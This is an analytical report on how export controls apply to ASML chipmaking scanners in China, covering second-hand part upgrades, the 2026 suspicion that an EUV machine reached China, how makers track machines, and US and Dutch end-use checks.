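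Knowing which part was installed may not be enough to tell a repair from an upgrade. A manufacturer may stop making the original version and supply a newer one that fits the same machine but performs better, so a fab that orders it to replace a failed part could still end up with a better scanner. Tom's Hardware also notes that many scanner parts are meant to be replaced, and that repairs are harder to distinguish from upgrades when the original maker does not do the work.

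The 1% throughput rule has a similar difficulty. The US version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), covers equipment "designed or modified" to raise a controlled scanner's hourly output by more than 1%, averaged over any period. A scanner that has broken down processes no wafers, so any successful repair raises its average by far more than 1%. The bureau presumably did not mean to count every repair as an upgrade, and the words "designed or modified" suggest that an ordinary replacement part is not covered. But the entry does not specify whether to compare the machine with its original performance or with its condition just before the work.

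For a scanner in the middle band, the distinction often does not affect whether ASML needs a Dutch licence. An identical replacement stage is still a specially designed part, so ASML needs a licence for it, just as it does for a better one. The distinction matters when the government decides whether to grant the licence and on what conditions.

The US rules appear to have moved in the same direction. The December 2024 entry for middle-band scanners had no general mention of components. The version in Base's *ECCN 3B993*, an unofficial online copy of the control list, also covers specially designed components and accessories. A separate US entry covers add-ons that improve resolution and overlay. If it requires a gain in both, it probably would not cover a better stage, which leaves resolution unchanged. The stage could still need a licence as a specially designed component.

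### Calibration data and software locks

A new part is useful only if the rest of the scanner can correct for its flaws. The surfaces used to measure a stage's position are never perfectly flat, and every sensor has small errors. The scanner's software uses stored calibration data to compensate for these errors. A used stage from another scanner has different errors, so running it with the original stage's data could make overlay worse.

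A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times warned that removing a stage without factory calibration could cause serious damage. The reported upgrades are still possible, since engineers who once worked on such machines would know about this risk. But buying a better stage does not guarantee better overlay, so measurements taken after the installation would be much better evidence of an upgrade than an invoice for the part.

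Calibration records could also help distinguish a repair from an upgrade, because they can show how the scanner performed when new and before and after the work. ASML may hold some of these records for machines it installed and serviced. Remote monitoring might show later changes, but a fab that uses outside engineers may not share the results.

Software can also limit what a scanner does. A maker can sell a machine with some functions switched off and later provide a key that activates them. The key could raise the machine's performance above an export-control limit without any change to its hardware. In its December 2024 rule on software keys, BIS expressly left these dormant functions to its existing policies, which vary between product categories. The published accounts of the Financial Times investigation concern physical parts. They do not mention fabs bypassing software locks or explain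 whether ASML's software would work with parts from other suppliers.

### BIS's red flags for altered machines

ASML or another supplier may discover an upgrade when a fab asks for help with the altered machine. Red Flag 23, a warning from the Bureau of Industry and Security, applies if a third party altered an item after export for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. The supplier has to resolve the concern before it services, upgrades or maintains the machine.

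If a fab that made 28 nm chips changed the stage to start 7 nm production, the red flag would clearly apply. It would apply less clearly to a fab that already made 7 nm chips and upgraded its scanner to get more working chips per wafer, because the machine performs better but its use is arguably no more advanced. BIS could reply that the fab needed a licence for that use anyway, which would give the supplier a different reason not to help.

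Red Flag 21 could apply earlier, when someone orders the part. It covers orders where the final owner or user is uncertain, such as an order of chipmaking equipment for a distributor that has no factory. BIS reasons that suppliers normally know who will use such equipment because they customise or install it. But a seller of used parts often does neither, so it may know much less about the buyer than ASML would.

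The red flags affect only suppliers whose goods or services fall under US rules. They also work best if the original maker still visits the machine. If ASML refused to service a scanner with an unknown stage, the fab might rely more on the engineers who had installed the stage. Tom's Hardware's *chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* describes the use of outside engineers and parts as preparation for a possible ban on servicing.

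### Who controls a second-hand part

No single government controls a part throughout its life. A country can require a licence to export a part from its territory, even if the part was made elsewhere. The Netherlands can therefore control a used ASML stage that leaves a Dutch warehouse, but its export rules do not automatically apply when a chipmaker in another country sells the same stage.

The United States claims wider jurisdiction. A part made in America remains subject to US rules after export, including when someone sells it within China. It is uncertain whether US rules cover a Dutch-made stage, for much the same reasons that it is uncertain whether they cover a complete Dutch scanner.

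If the part is already in China, there may be no export for another government to license. US rules on transfers within a country could still apply, but only if the part is subject to US export controls. American engineers could also break US rules by helping an advanced fab, even if the part needs no licence. The exception for Americans employed by ASML and other companies based in allied countries may not cover an American working independently.

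The published accounts do not identify the companies that sold the parts or the countries they came from, so it is hard to say whether the reported upgrades were illegal. The Financial Times described the upgrades as bypassing export controls, which could mean either that someone shipped parts without a required licence or that the parts did not need one. Only the first would be a clear violation by the seller.

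### The damaged scanner and the Zeiss lenses

Two other reports describe people taking ASML machines apart or reusing their parts. One is better supported than the other, but neither shows that a fab upgraded a production scanner.

In October 2025, The National Interest alleged that Chinese engineers had damaged an older ASML immersion machine while taking it apart to copy it, and then asked ASML for help. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeats the allegation and attributes it to the magazine's unnamed sources. It does not identify the machine's owner, location or exact model, and it includes no confirmation from ASML.

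This is weak evidence. Damage during disassembly is plausible because the parts have to fit precisely, but that does not show this incident happened. Even if it did, it would not contradict the Financial Times investigation two months later, because taking a whole scanner apart to learn how it works is much harder than replacing a part that its maker designed to be replaceable.

The report about Zeiss lenses is better supported. In 2026 Olcott and Zijing Wu wrote in the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company spun out of SiCarrier, was using projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss in its immersion scanner. According to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, this came from two people familiar with the matter. Zeiss said it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders told the newspaper that such lenses could be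 obtained on China's secondary market.

Zeiss's statement is consistent with a second-hand purchase but does not confirm one. The evidence is moderate because two people made a specific claim about a named product, but nobody has published physical evidence for it, such as a serial number or photographs that would trace a lens back to an ASML machine. TNW notes that the newspaper did not allege anything unlawful.

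If the claim is true and the lenses came out of working ASML scanners, China would lose an existing scanner for each new one it makes. TNW reports that Yuliangsheng expects to make 12 scanners by the end of 2026, which would need 12 projection lenses. Lenses from scrapped machines or spare stock would avoid this loss, but their supply is also limited. Huawei's investment in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a Chinese maker of precision optics, is consistent with an effort to find a replacement for these lenses.

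According to Chip Briefing, Reuters reported in December 2025 that parts from older ASML machines had helped a Chinese team build an EUV prototype, based on accounts from two people. Together with the Zeiss report, this makes it more credible that Chinese companies can obtain valuable scanner parts. It does not show that those parts improved the scanners on SMIC's or Huawei's production lines.

### Whether the upgrades raised output

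The best public measurements are of finished chips. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, said Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was made with China's most advanced process so far. Fudzilla reports that TechInsights found SMIC was still pushing multipatterning beyond 7 nm. This is good evidence that SMIC's process had improved, but it does not show which machines SMIC used or how many chips it made.

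Newer scanners could explain at least part of the improvement. China's newest production lines use the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which ASML shipped before the Dutch government revoked its export licences for them. Both have better stages than the NXT:1980i. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese fabs own 22 NXT:2050i machines and six NXT:2000i machines. If SMIC made its latest chips on these newer scanners, it may not have needed second-hand parts to reach the required overlay.

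The same group estimates that Chinese companies also bought about 90 new NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025. If an upgrade raises a scanner's useful output by 10%, upgrading ten machines adds as much capacity as buying one. Matching the 2025 purchases would therefore require upgrading 890 scanners, far more than the 270 that China is thought to own. However, many of the new machines probably went to fabs that make memory or mature chips. An advanced fab that cannot buy another scanner has more reason to improve the ones it has.

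Fabs can also improve overlay by using their existing machines differently. ChinaTalk lists three methods: printing related layers on the same scanner, measuring more wafers and repeating bad exposures. Each method makes production less flexible or takes up equipment. Engineers also learn to control a process better over time. Higher yield could come from any of these changes or from several at once.

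Some evidence pointed against a large increase in output. Four days before Olcott's article, McGuire argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that its next AI chip would be less powerful than its best current one. He thought SMIC and other Chinese fabs might be struggling to make high-performance chips at scale. His argument concerns Huawei's product plans rather than its factories, and a fab could increase its output while its chips fell further behind. Still, it weakens the case for treating the anonymous claims as evidence of a major breakthrough.

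The claim that fabs fitted better parts is more credible than the claim that the upgrades substantially raised AI chip production. Several people described the same types of upgrade, and the parts could plausibly have the reported effect. But the size of that effect depends on how close the fabs were to their overlay limits, and the published accounts do not include the measurements needed to estimate it.

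A convincing test would compare the same scanner before and after the new parts were fitted, while it printed the same layers of the same chip. The fab's records could show the scanner's overlay, its speed, how often staff repeated an exposure and the yield of its wafers. Results from similar scanners without new parts would help rule out other changes in the process as the cause. Outsiders could learn a little by cutting open chips of one design made at different times and measuring how well their layers line up. Better alignment in the later chips would show that production had improved, but outsiders would still need the fab's service records to link the improvement to a particular part.

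## The 2026 suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China

In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML has never been free to sell one there, and a whole machine, at about 180 tonnes, would be harder to divert than parts. The US government has published no evidence for Lutnick's concern. ASML's reply describes in unusual detail how a toolmaker tracks its machines.

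### From a private meeting to a public denial

Lutnick raised the matter in a series of meetings with ASML's senior leaders, including one in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*. ASML told him that China had no such machine. After the April meeting, it wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and began circulating it in Washington.

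The dispute was still private in early May, when ASML's chief executive gave TechCrunch the interview *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. Asked about reports that former employees had copied the technology in China, Fouquet said ASML knew where all its EUV machines were. He said customers were using them or ASML had taken them back after they were dismantled.

Bloomberg made Lutnick's concern public on 19 June. Several senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had shipped specialised equipment for transporting EUV machines to China, along with components that could be used in the machines. They refused to show the evidence because of its sensitivity. They also declined to say whether they had seen any sign of an actual machine, or why the government had not acted on the evidence.

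The same officials complained that ASML had rushed DUV scanners to China before Dutch restrictions took effect, although those shipments were legal. They also accused it of helping SwaySure, the Huawei-linked memory maker, to withstand US rules. Bloomberg notes that those rules still allow foreign companies to do some business with SwaySure, and that Washington could ban that business. These complaints help explain why officials distrust ASML, but they are not evidence of where its EUV machines are.

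The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that Dutch customs would be responsible for any investigation and that the government had not started one. He repeated on 2 July that the government was not investigating, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Some people briefed on the US claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded".

Little has changed since. At the end of July, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) noted that there was still no public evidence that an EUV machine had reached China. In late November, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle as Netherlands Vows to Resist Trump's* (Bakolia, 2026) added nothing to the June concern and ASML's denial. In an interview reported on 2 December, Fouquet said again that ASML knows where every EUV machine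 is and how it is running, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026).

### How the accusation and the denial could both be true

ASML denied having shipped an EUV machine to China, or "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US*, Reuters). It gave Bloomberg the same words in response to the officials' claims about components and transport equipment.

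The officials' claim covers more than the denial does. They referred to components that "could be used" in EUV systems, which might include parts ASML designed for DUV scanners or for both kinds of machine. Some overlap between the two kinds is likely, since Fouquet told TechCrunch that ASML could build an EUV machine only because 80% of it already existed in earlier knowledge and products. The denial may also not cover transport equipment, because a lifting frame or a shipping container is not used "in" a machine.

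Shared parts might also be legal to export. The Dutch foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues that exporters need a licence for equipment, components and technology that "explicitly fall under" the rules. A part not on the control lists may not need one, even if someone later builds it into an EUV machine.

ASML's denial concerns only its own shipments. The Economist reports that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a complete machine reached China, but some believe that related components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, so a part could reach China without ASML handling it.

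The Next Web argues that it would have been close to suicidal for ASML to risk its export licence for one Chinese customer. This is a good reason to doubt that ASML knowingly sent a machine, but it gives little reason to doubt that a supplier or broker with much less to lose did so.

To test the officials' claim, an outsider would need to know which items went to China, when, and who received them. A part number might be enough to show whether an item was made for EUV. Without these details, the claim about components is possible but unsupported. The suspicion about a whole machine is weaker still, because no official has publicly claimed to have seen evidence of one.

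### What ASML's count covers

ASML's document lists 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 that are decommissioned, with none in China. According to The Economist, these 340 machines are all the EUV machines the company has produced. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, wrote that ASML was trying to "prove a negative". This is usually very difficult, but a complete list of machines makes it easier. If officials could find all 340 machines, or their remains, outside China, they would know that no ASML EUV machine was there.

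The document is a statement by an interested party. ASML reports its EUV sales to investors, so outsiders can check the total against its accounts, but not the locations. A government could ask each customer to show its machines and compare the serial numbers with ASML's list. This would be practical because a handful of large chipmakers own most of the machines. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done this.

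The evidence is strongest for the 314 machines in use. According to the document, ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity". A lost connection does not show where a machine has gone, and a network fault would look the same at first, but ASML keeps engineers inside its customers' fabs who could check whether the machine was still there. A stolen machine would be offline for as long as it took to dismantle, ship and reassemble, and the fab would have to explain why it was missing.

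The document adds that customers cannot remove or relocate an EUV machine without ASML because of the specialised handling it requires. This claim depends on ASML's control over the necessary skills and equipment. The alleged shipments of transport equipment are therefore relevant, because having such equipment in China would make it somewhat easier to move a machine there, although it would not show that a machine had arrived.

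Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality for country's chip sector* that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that an EUV machine had reached China, because these machines travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation, calibration and servicing. The need for servicing is a good argument against a working production line, but a weak one if engineers only want to take the machine apart, since it would never have to print a chip.

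The 26 decommissioned machines are about one in thirteen of the total. A switched-off machine sends no data, so the automatic alarms don't help and ASML has to rely on its records of who dismantled the machine and where the pieces went. Fouquet's statement that dismantled machines "came back to us" is reassuring if it covers all 26, but it leaves open what happened to their parts afterwards, such as whether ASML scrapped them or used them as spares.

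Parts also leave machines that are still in use. The Economist reports that ASML says its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. This should make new parts hard to steal, but worn parts may get less attention once an engineer has removed them. A worn part would be useless to a chipmaker but still valuable to someone trying to learn how ASML made it.

A single EUV machine contains roughly 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems, according to Gilli and colleagues. Across 340 machines:

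340 × 700,000 = 238 million parts

Most of these are screws, cables and other items of no strategic interest. Even so, a list that accounts for every machine does not record all the parts that have been inside them.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

Six months before Lutnick's concern became public, Reuters reported that China had built an EUV machine of its own. According to The Economist's summary, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but most industry experts thought a fully functional machine could take a decade.

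Lutnick's suspicion can be correct only if one of ASML's 340 machines is missing, whereas the Shenzhen team could have built its prototype even if all of them are accounted for. Finding an EUV machine in a Chinese laboratory would therefore not show that ASML's count was wrong unless investigators also established that ASML had built it.

Reuters reported that parts from older ASML machines had helped the team. Gilli and colleagues write that the engineers studied such machines and their components in order to copy them. Neither they nor The Economist says the older machines were EUV models. DUV scanners could have supplied useful parts for positioning wafers or measuring alignment, but not the optics. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine needs mirrors in a vacuum instead of the lenses a DUV scanner uses.

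Fouquet told TechCrunch that "to reverse-engineer anything, you first need to have the machine", and that the facts pointed to very little Chinese progress, if any. His argument is reasonable for a complete copy, but weaker for a team that reportedly combined parts from older machines with the knowledge of former ASML employees. He also said that ASML keeps EUV documents and training from its staff in China. That would not stop an engineer who had learned about EUV elsewhere from later taking a job in Shenzhen. ASML says that it cannot control where former employees work, but that they remain bound by confidentiality agreements.

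Gilli and colleagues think that access to a machine or its parts would help China mainly with individual components. Much of the difficulty is in making the parts work together without heat or vibration from one disturbing another, which ASML's engineers and suppliers learned to do over decades. On this view, even a stolen machine would save China less time than Washington fears, but it would still save some. A team stuck on one subsystem might gain a great deal from a single example of it.

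If the officials are right about components, the prototype is the obvious place for those parts to have gone. This is speculation, but it would fit the fact that the officials discussed components but declined to say whether they had seen evidence of a machine.

### How a maker can know where a machine is

A maker can track a machine through its network connection, service visits, parts orders and software. Each provides different information, and they work best together.

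A connected scanner can send error messages, sensor readings and wafer counts to its maker. These let engineers spot a failing part before it stops production. The data also show that the machine is running, but not necessarily where it is, because they normally pass through the customer's own network. A maker could add a motion sensor that locks the machine after a move until an engineer resets it. The passages Bloomberg quotes from ASML's document describe alarms for lost connections and odd behaviour, but do not mention such a lock.

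A service visit is better evidence of a machine's location than any signal, but only for the day of the visit. EUV machines need so much servicing that engineers visit almost constantly. Gilli and colleagues put ASML's customer-support workforce at about 10,000 engineers, who work twelve-hour day and night shifts in fabs around the world.

Orders for parts can reveal machines that the maker does not know about. If a part wears out after two years, a fab with ten registered scanners should order about five a year. If it orders eight, it may be running sixteen scanners, or it may be stockpiling parts in case of new export controls. The maker would have to ask which, and in China the answer would often be stockpiling.

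Software can give the maker some control as well as information. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A stop command sent over a network works only if the machine is online, while an expiring software key would work even offline. It is not publicly known which method ASML would use.

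### Why immersion scanners in China are harder to follow

ASML's document and Fouquet's assurances concern EUV machines. They do not show that the company knows where each of its immersion DUV scanners in China is or how each is used.

| Source of information | EUV machines worldwide | Immersion DUV scanners in China |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | Documented: ASML states that it detects lost connections | Unknown: no public count of connected machines |
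| Service visits | Documented: ASML engineers work inside customers' fabs | Partly documented: ASML services many machines, but outside engineers reportedly work on some |
| Parts orders | ASML states that its engineers handle the components | Incomplete: fabs reportedly buy parts second-hand |
| Remote shutdown | Reported in 2024 for machines in Taiwan | Not established |

A fab may keep a scanner offline for ordinary reasons, such as protecting its manufacturing recipes. Chinese security law may also limit what the fab can share, as SemiAnalysis has argued about American tools. An alarm for lost connections is useless if the machine was never connected, and of little use if its owner often disconnects it.

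Fouquet himself has said that these scanners would keep running if ASML withdrew its engineers, because other technicians would soon take over. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026) reports that he said this at a forum in November 2026, with a senior State Department official present, and adds that ASML would no longer be able to monitor the machines' condition. He was arguing against a ban on servicing, so he had a reason to play down the fabs' dependence on his company. But if he is right, the absence of service calls would not show that a scanner had stopped working.

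IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, that the fabs' yields would suffer after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Even on that estimate, a fab could move a scanner and use it for about a year before it badly needed ASML's help. Moving it would still require skilled engineers, though apparently not always from ASML.

Location tracking cannot detect cross-fab processing, because the scanner never moves. The scanner's data might still reveal it. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 28 nm wafer needs about ten immersion exposures and a 7 nm wafer about 40. If the scanner recorded the identity of each wafer, one that returned 40 times would stand out. But a restricted fab that borrowed the scanner for a single layer might send each wafer only two or three times, which would look like ordinary production. The rest of the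 wafer's history would be in the restricted fab's records, which ASML has no general right to see.

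## US end-use checks inside China

A toolmaker usually sees only what a fab chooses to show it. The US government can also conduct end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign company to judge whether it is a reliable buyer of American goods or to see what it has done with goods it already has. Checks in China need the Chinese government's cooperation, and none took place for more than two years before October 2022. They resumed after BIS threatened to restrict companies that it could not inspect. A check can reveal that a machine is missing but is poorly suited to finding out whose chips a machine has been making.

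### How a check works

A pre-licence check takes place before BIS decides whether to license an export, and a post-shipment verification after delivery. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, BIS can verify even shipments that did not need a licence.

Suppose that an American company has sold an etching machine to a 28 nm fab in Shanghai. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps, which would work roughly like this:

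1. A BIS specialist picks out the shipment from export records, licences and intelligence reports, and a supervisor approves the check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and an export control officer arranges a date through the US embassy. The specialist also tries to get the licence conditions, the invoice and a technical description from the exporter.
3. The officer visits the fab, looks for the machine and collects evidence, such as photographs and shipping papers.
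4. The officer recommends a rating. "Favourable" means that the fab is following the rules, "unfavourable" that there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" that the officer could not complete the check. A supervisor makes the final decision.
5. After an unfavourable or unverified result, BIS puts the company on an internal watch list. It also opens an investigative lead if the result was unfavourable, or considers the company for the public Unverified List if it was unverified.

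A pre-licence check takes place before the machine is exported, so the officer investigates the buyer. At a fab, the officer might confirm that the company operates at the address on the application and has a believable use for the machine.

Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, BIS must send its requests for end-use checks to China's Ministry of Commerce, whose officials usually accompany the visitor. The same ministry issues the end-user statements that American exporters generally need when they apply to ship listed goods worth more than $50,000. The ministry therefore vouches for the buyer and influences when BIS can check on that buyer.

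### The threat of listing

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced a penalty for companies when a foreign government prevents end-use checks on them. The government has 60 days from BIS's request to allow the visit. If it does not, BIS starts to place the company on the Unverified List and a second 60-day period begins, according to JD Supra. If there is still no visit by the end of that period, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List.

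The Unverified List is much milder than the Entity List. Exporters can still supply a company on it, but they cannot use licence exceptions, and they must get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence.

Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) notes that restrictions under the policy escalate whether the company or its government prevents a check. This penalises companies that would welcome a visit, but it also gives them a reason to press Beijing to allow one.

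China's cooperation improved quickly. BIS official Kevin Kurland said in January 2024 that before the policy change, China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years". BIS then completed more than 130 checks there in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that BIS also removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them.

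The timing suggests that the threat mattered, though the end of China's pandemic restrictions that winter would have made visits easier anyway. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on 7 October, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended in early December. That month BIS said that China was already more receptive, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023).

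The memory maker YMTC is the chipmaker that came closest to being put on the Entity List over a blocked visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put it on the Unverified List with 30 other Chinese organisations when it announced the policy, and added it to the Entity List that December. But BIS justified the December listing by the risk that YMTC would pass American technology to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, so the case is not a clear example. BIS did carry out the threat against Russia, moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

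Chinese companies may have been less worried by 2026 that BIS would punish them for refusing a visit. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained in a letter in late July that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. She also cited reports that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. The US-China trade truce began three weeks after the last additions, which may explain the pause.

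### Officers, money and visits

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) found that BIS had a total budget of $191 million and 11 export control officers in nine places, including mainland China and Hong Kong. The subcommittee's majority staff, who wrote the report, were mainly investigating chips in Russian weapons, but the same officers also cover China. The staff repeated a former official's account that BIS had had only one employee proficient in Mandarin.

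In March 2025 an advocacy group cited reports that two officers covered all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). Worldwide, BIS had 12 officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), put the worldwide number at 25 in July 2026 and asked Congress for 65. He did not say how many of them were or would be in China.

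Enforcement funding has also grown. It was $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026). Kessler put it at $122 million for 2026, a 40% increase, and requested $301 million for 2027. Only part of this money funds end-use checks, because it also pays for investigators in the United States. Hiring may be slow in any case, since GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan even though its funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

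The best figures for China are in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which counts the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports for each verification |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
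| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 seem to contradict Kurland's statement that China allowed no checks for two years, probably because the auditors included Hong Kong and counted verifications that BIS approved, whether or not anyone carried them out.

Of the 642 verifications approved over the five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and 23 of those had never taken place. Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists had not closed the files, and half of these had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, because their software does not send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had not adequately enforced the controls, arguing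 that checks are only one part of its work.

The public version of the audit redacts the contents of the 23 unchecked shipments. Together they were worth $1.75 million, so they cannot have included an immersion scanner, which costs tens of millions of dollars.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them pre-licence checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* does not give a separate figure for China. A law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to report yearly to congressional committees on end-use checks involving listed companies, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains.

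The ratio of one check for every 10,000 exports understates how well officers could cover lithography, because those exports include every kind of American product and China has far fewer chipmaking machines. At the 2024 rate, officers could visit each of China's roughly 340 immersion scanners in two years, and much sooner if they checked all the scanners at a fab on the same day. For lithography, the limits on what officers have the right to inspect and what they could learn from an inspection are a bigger problem than the number of visits.

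### What a visitor could find

BIS's checks cover items subject to US rules, and many ASML scanners in China may not be subject to them because of the exemption for allied countries. An officer inspecting an American etching machine might have no clear right to ask about a Dutch scanner nearby. The table assumes the machine is subject to US rules.

| Pathway | What an officer could see | What proof would usually require |
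|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Whether the machine with the right serial number is in the right building | Access to every machine on the exporter's list |
| Cross-fab processing | A wafer bridge, or carriers arriving from outside | Production records that identify the wafers |
| Unauthorised upgrade | An unfamiliar part, if it is visible | A technical inspection and overlay measurements |
| Change of use in place | Equipment that a 28 nm line would not need | Masks, production records or measurements of wafers |

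Relocation is the easiest of the three forms of diversion to detect, but an end-use check normally covers one shipment. Suppose a fab has 40 American machines and has moved two of them elsewhere. An officer who checks five machines at random has a 24% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Checking 20 raises the chance to 76%, and checking all 40 makes detection certain. Checking them all would take only a few more hours, so BIS could improve its chances by asking to see every listed machine at a site.

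Peters told Congress that BIS had fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List. He did not say whether an end-use check had helped uncover the transfers.

Cross-fab processing leaves much less visible evidence. A scanner exposing a neighbouring fab's wafer looks the same as one exposing the fab's own. The fab also knows that the officer is coming, so production on the day of the visit may not be typical. Several months of production records would be better evidence.

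A change of use is hard to see for similar reasons. A mask for a 7 nm-class layer looks much like any other to a visitor, although an expert could identify it from the design data or by measuring the pattern. Metrology data, the fab's own measurements of line widths and overlay, would be even more useful because they describe what the fab printed. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China* quotes a finding by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that a buyer can claim to be using a tool on an older line and that BIS has little capacity to prove otherwise.

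Detecting an unauthorised upgrade takes an engineer, and export control officers are typically investigators. Even an engineer would have to stop the scanner and open it to identify a new stage, and measuring the scanner's overlay would take longer.

### What officials may demand

US law allows BIS to inspect books and records, issue subpoenas and conduct investigations abroad, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. BIS can subpoena a toolmaker's installation and service records in the United States, but its officers have no police powers in Shanghai and can only request cooperation there.

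US officials can back up a request by threatening to put a company on the Unverified List. Under a 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company can be listed if it cannot show the goods or provide enough evidence "to confirm the disposition of the items". This clearly covers a machine's location. Whether it also covers months of production data is debatable, since "disposition" could refer only to what became of the machine. BIS could argue that it needs the data to verify the end use, which is part of the purpose of a check.

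A licence is a better basis for such a request. BIS could make access to production records, masks and measurements a condition of the licence, so that a fab that later refused would be in breach. This would not help with machines that BIS has already licensed without that condition or that needed no licence.

Chinese law may also prevent a fab from agreeing to a check. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and BIS says its agents have full law-enforcement powers. A willing fab might therefore need Beijing's permission for both the visit and the release of records. It would also have to consider its customers, whose chip designs are on the masks.

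### The Dutch side

For most scanners, a visit on behalf of the Dutch government would matter more than a US one. EU rules generally require an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares how it will use the machine, before a government grants an individual licence for a listed item. ASML's licences are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether their conditions name a building, limit the chips the fab may make or allow inspections.

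Dutch customs processes licence applications for the foreign ministry and would lead any investigation. Its officers can inspect shipments at Schiphol airport, but like BIS, they would need Chinese consent to inspect a cleanroom in Shanghai. ASML's engineers are therefore best placed to verify compliance with a Dutch licence, although ASML would then be checking on its own customers.

In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for sending technical information about chipmaking to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. The case concerned files rather than a machine or its parts, and did not involve a Chinese fab.

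### Proposals for better verification

Location reporting, which the House Select Committee recommended, would let US officials detect a relocated machine without a visit. The main objection is that the fab controls the building and the network, and has good reason to refuse a foreign transmitter near its customers' designs. Buyers might also switch to toolmakers that did not install transmitters, so the measure would work only if American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers adopted it together.

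Tamper evidence would help inspectors detect unauthorised upgrades. A maker could put numbered seals on the stage, lens and sensors, or have the software record the identity of each part. An inspector could then tell, without dismantling the scanner, that someone had opened it. But a broken seal looks the same after a repair as after an upgrade, so someone would still have to measure the machine's performance.

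Rewards for whistleblowers could produce the evidence that is hardest to get during a visit. A process engineer may know which wafers came from the fab next door and have access to the records that prove it. The most serious objection is the danger to that engineer, because Chinese authorities could treat sending such records to the US government as espionage. BIS would also need staff to follow up tips, but Kessler testified that its enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

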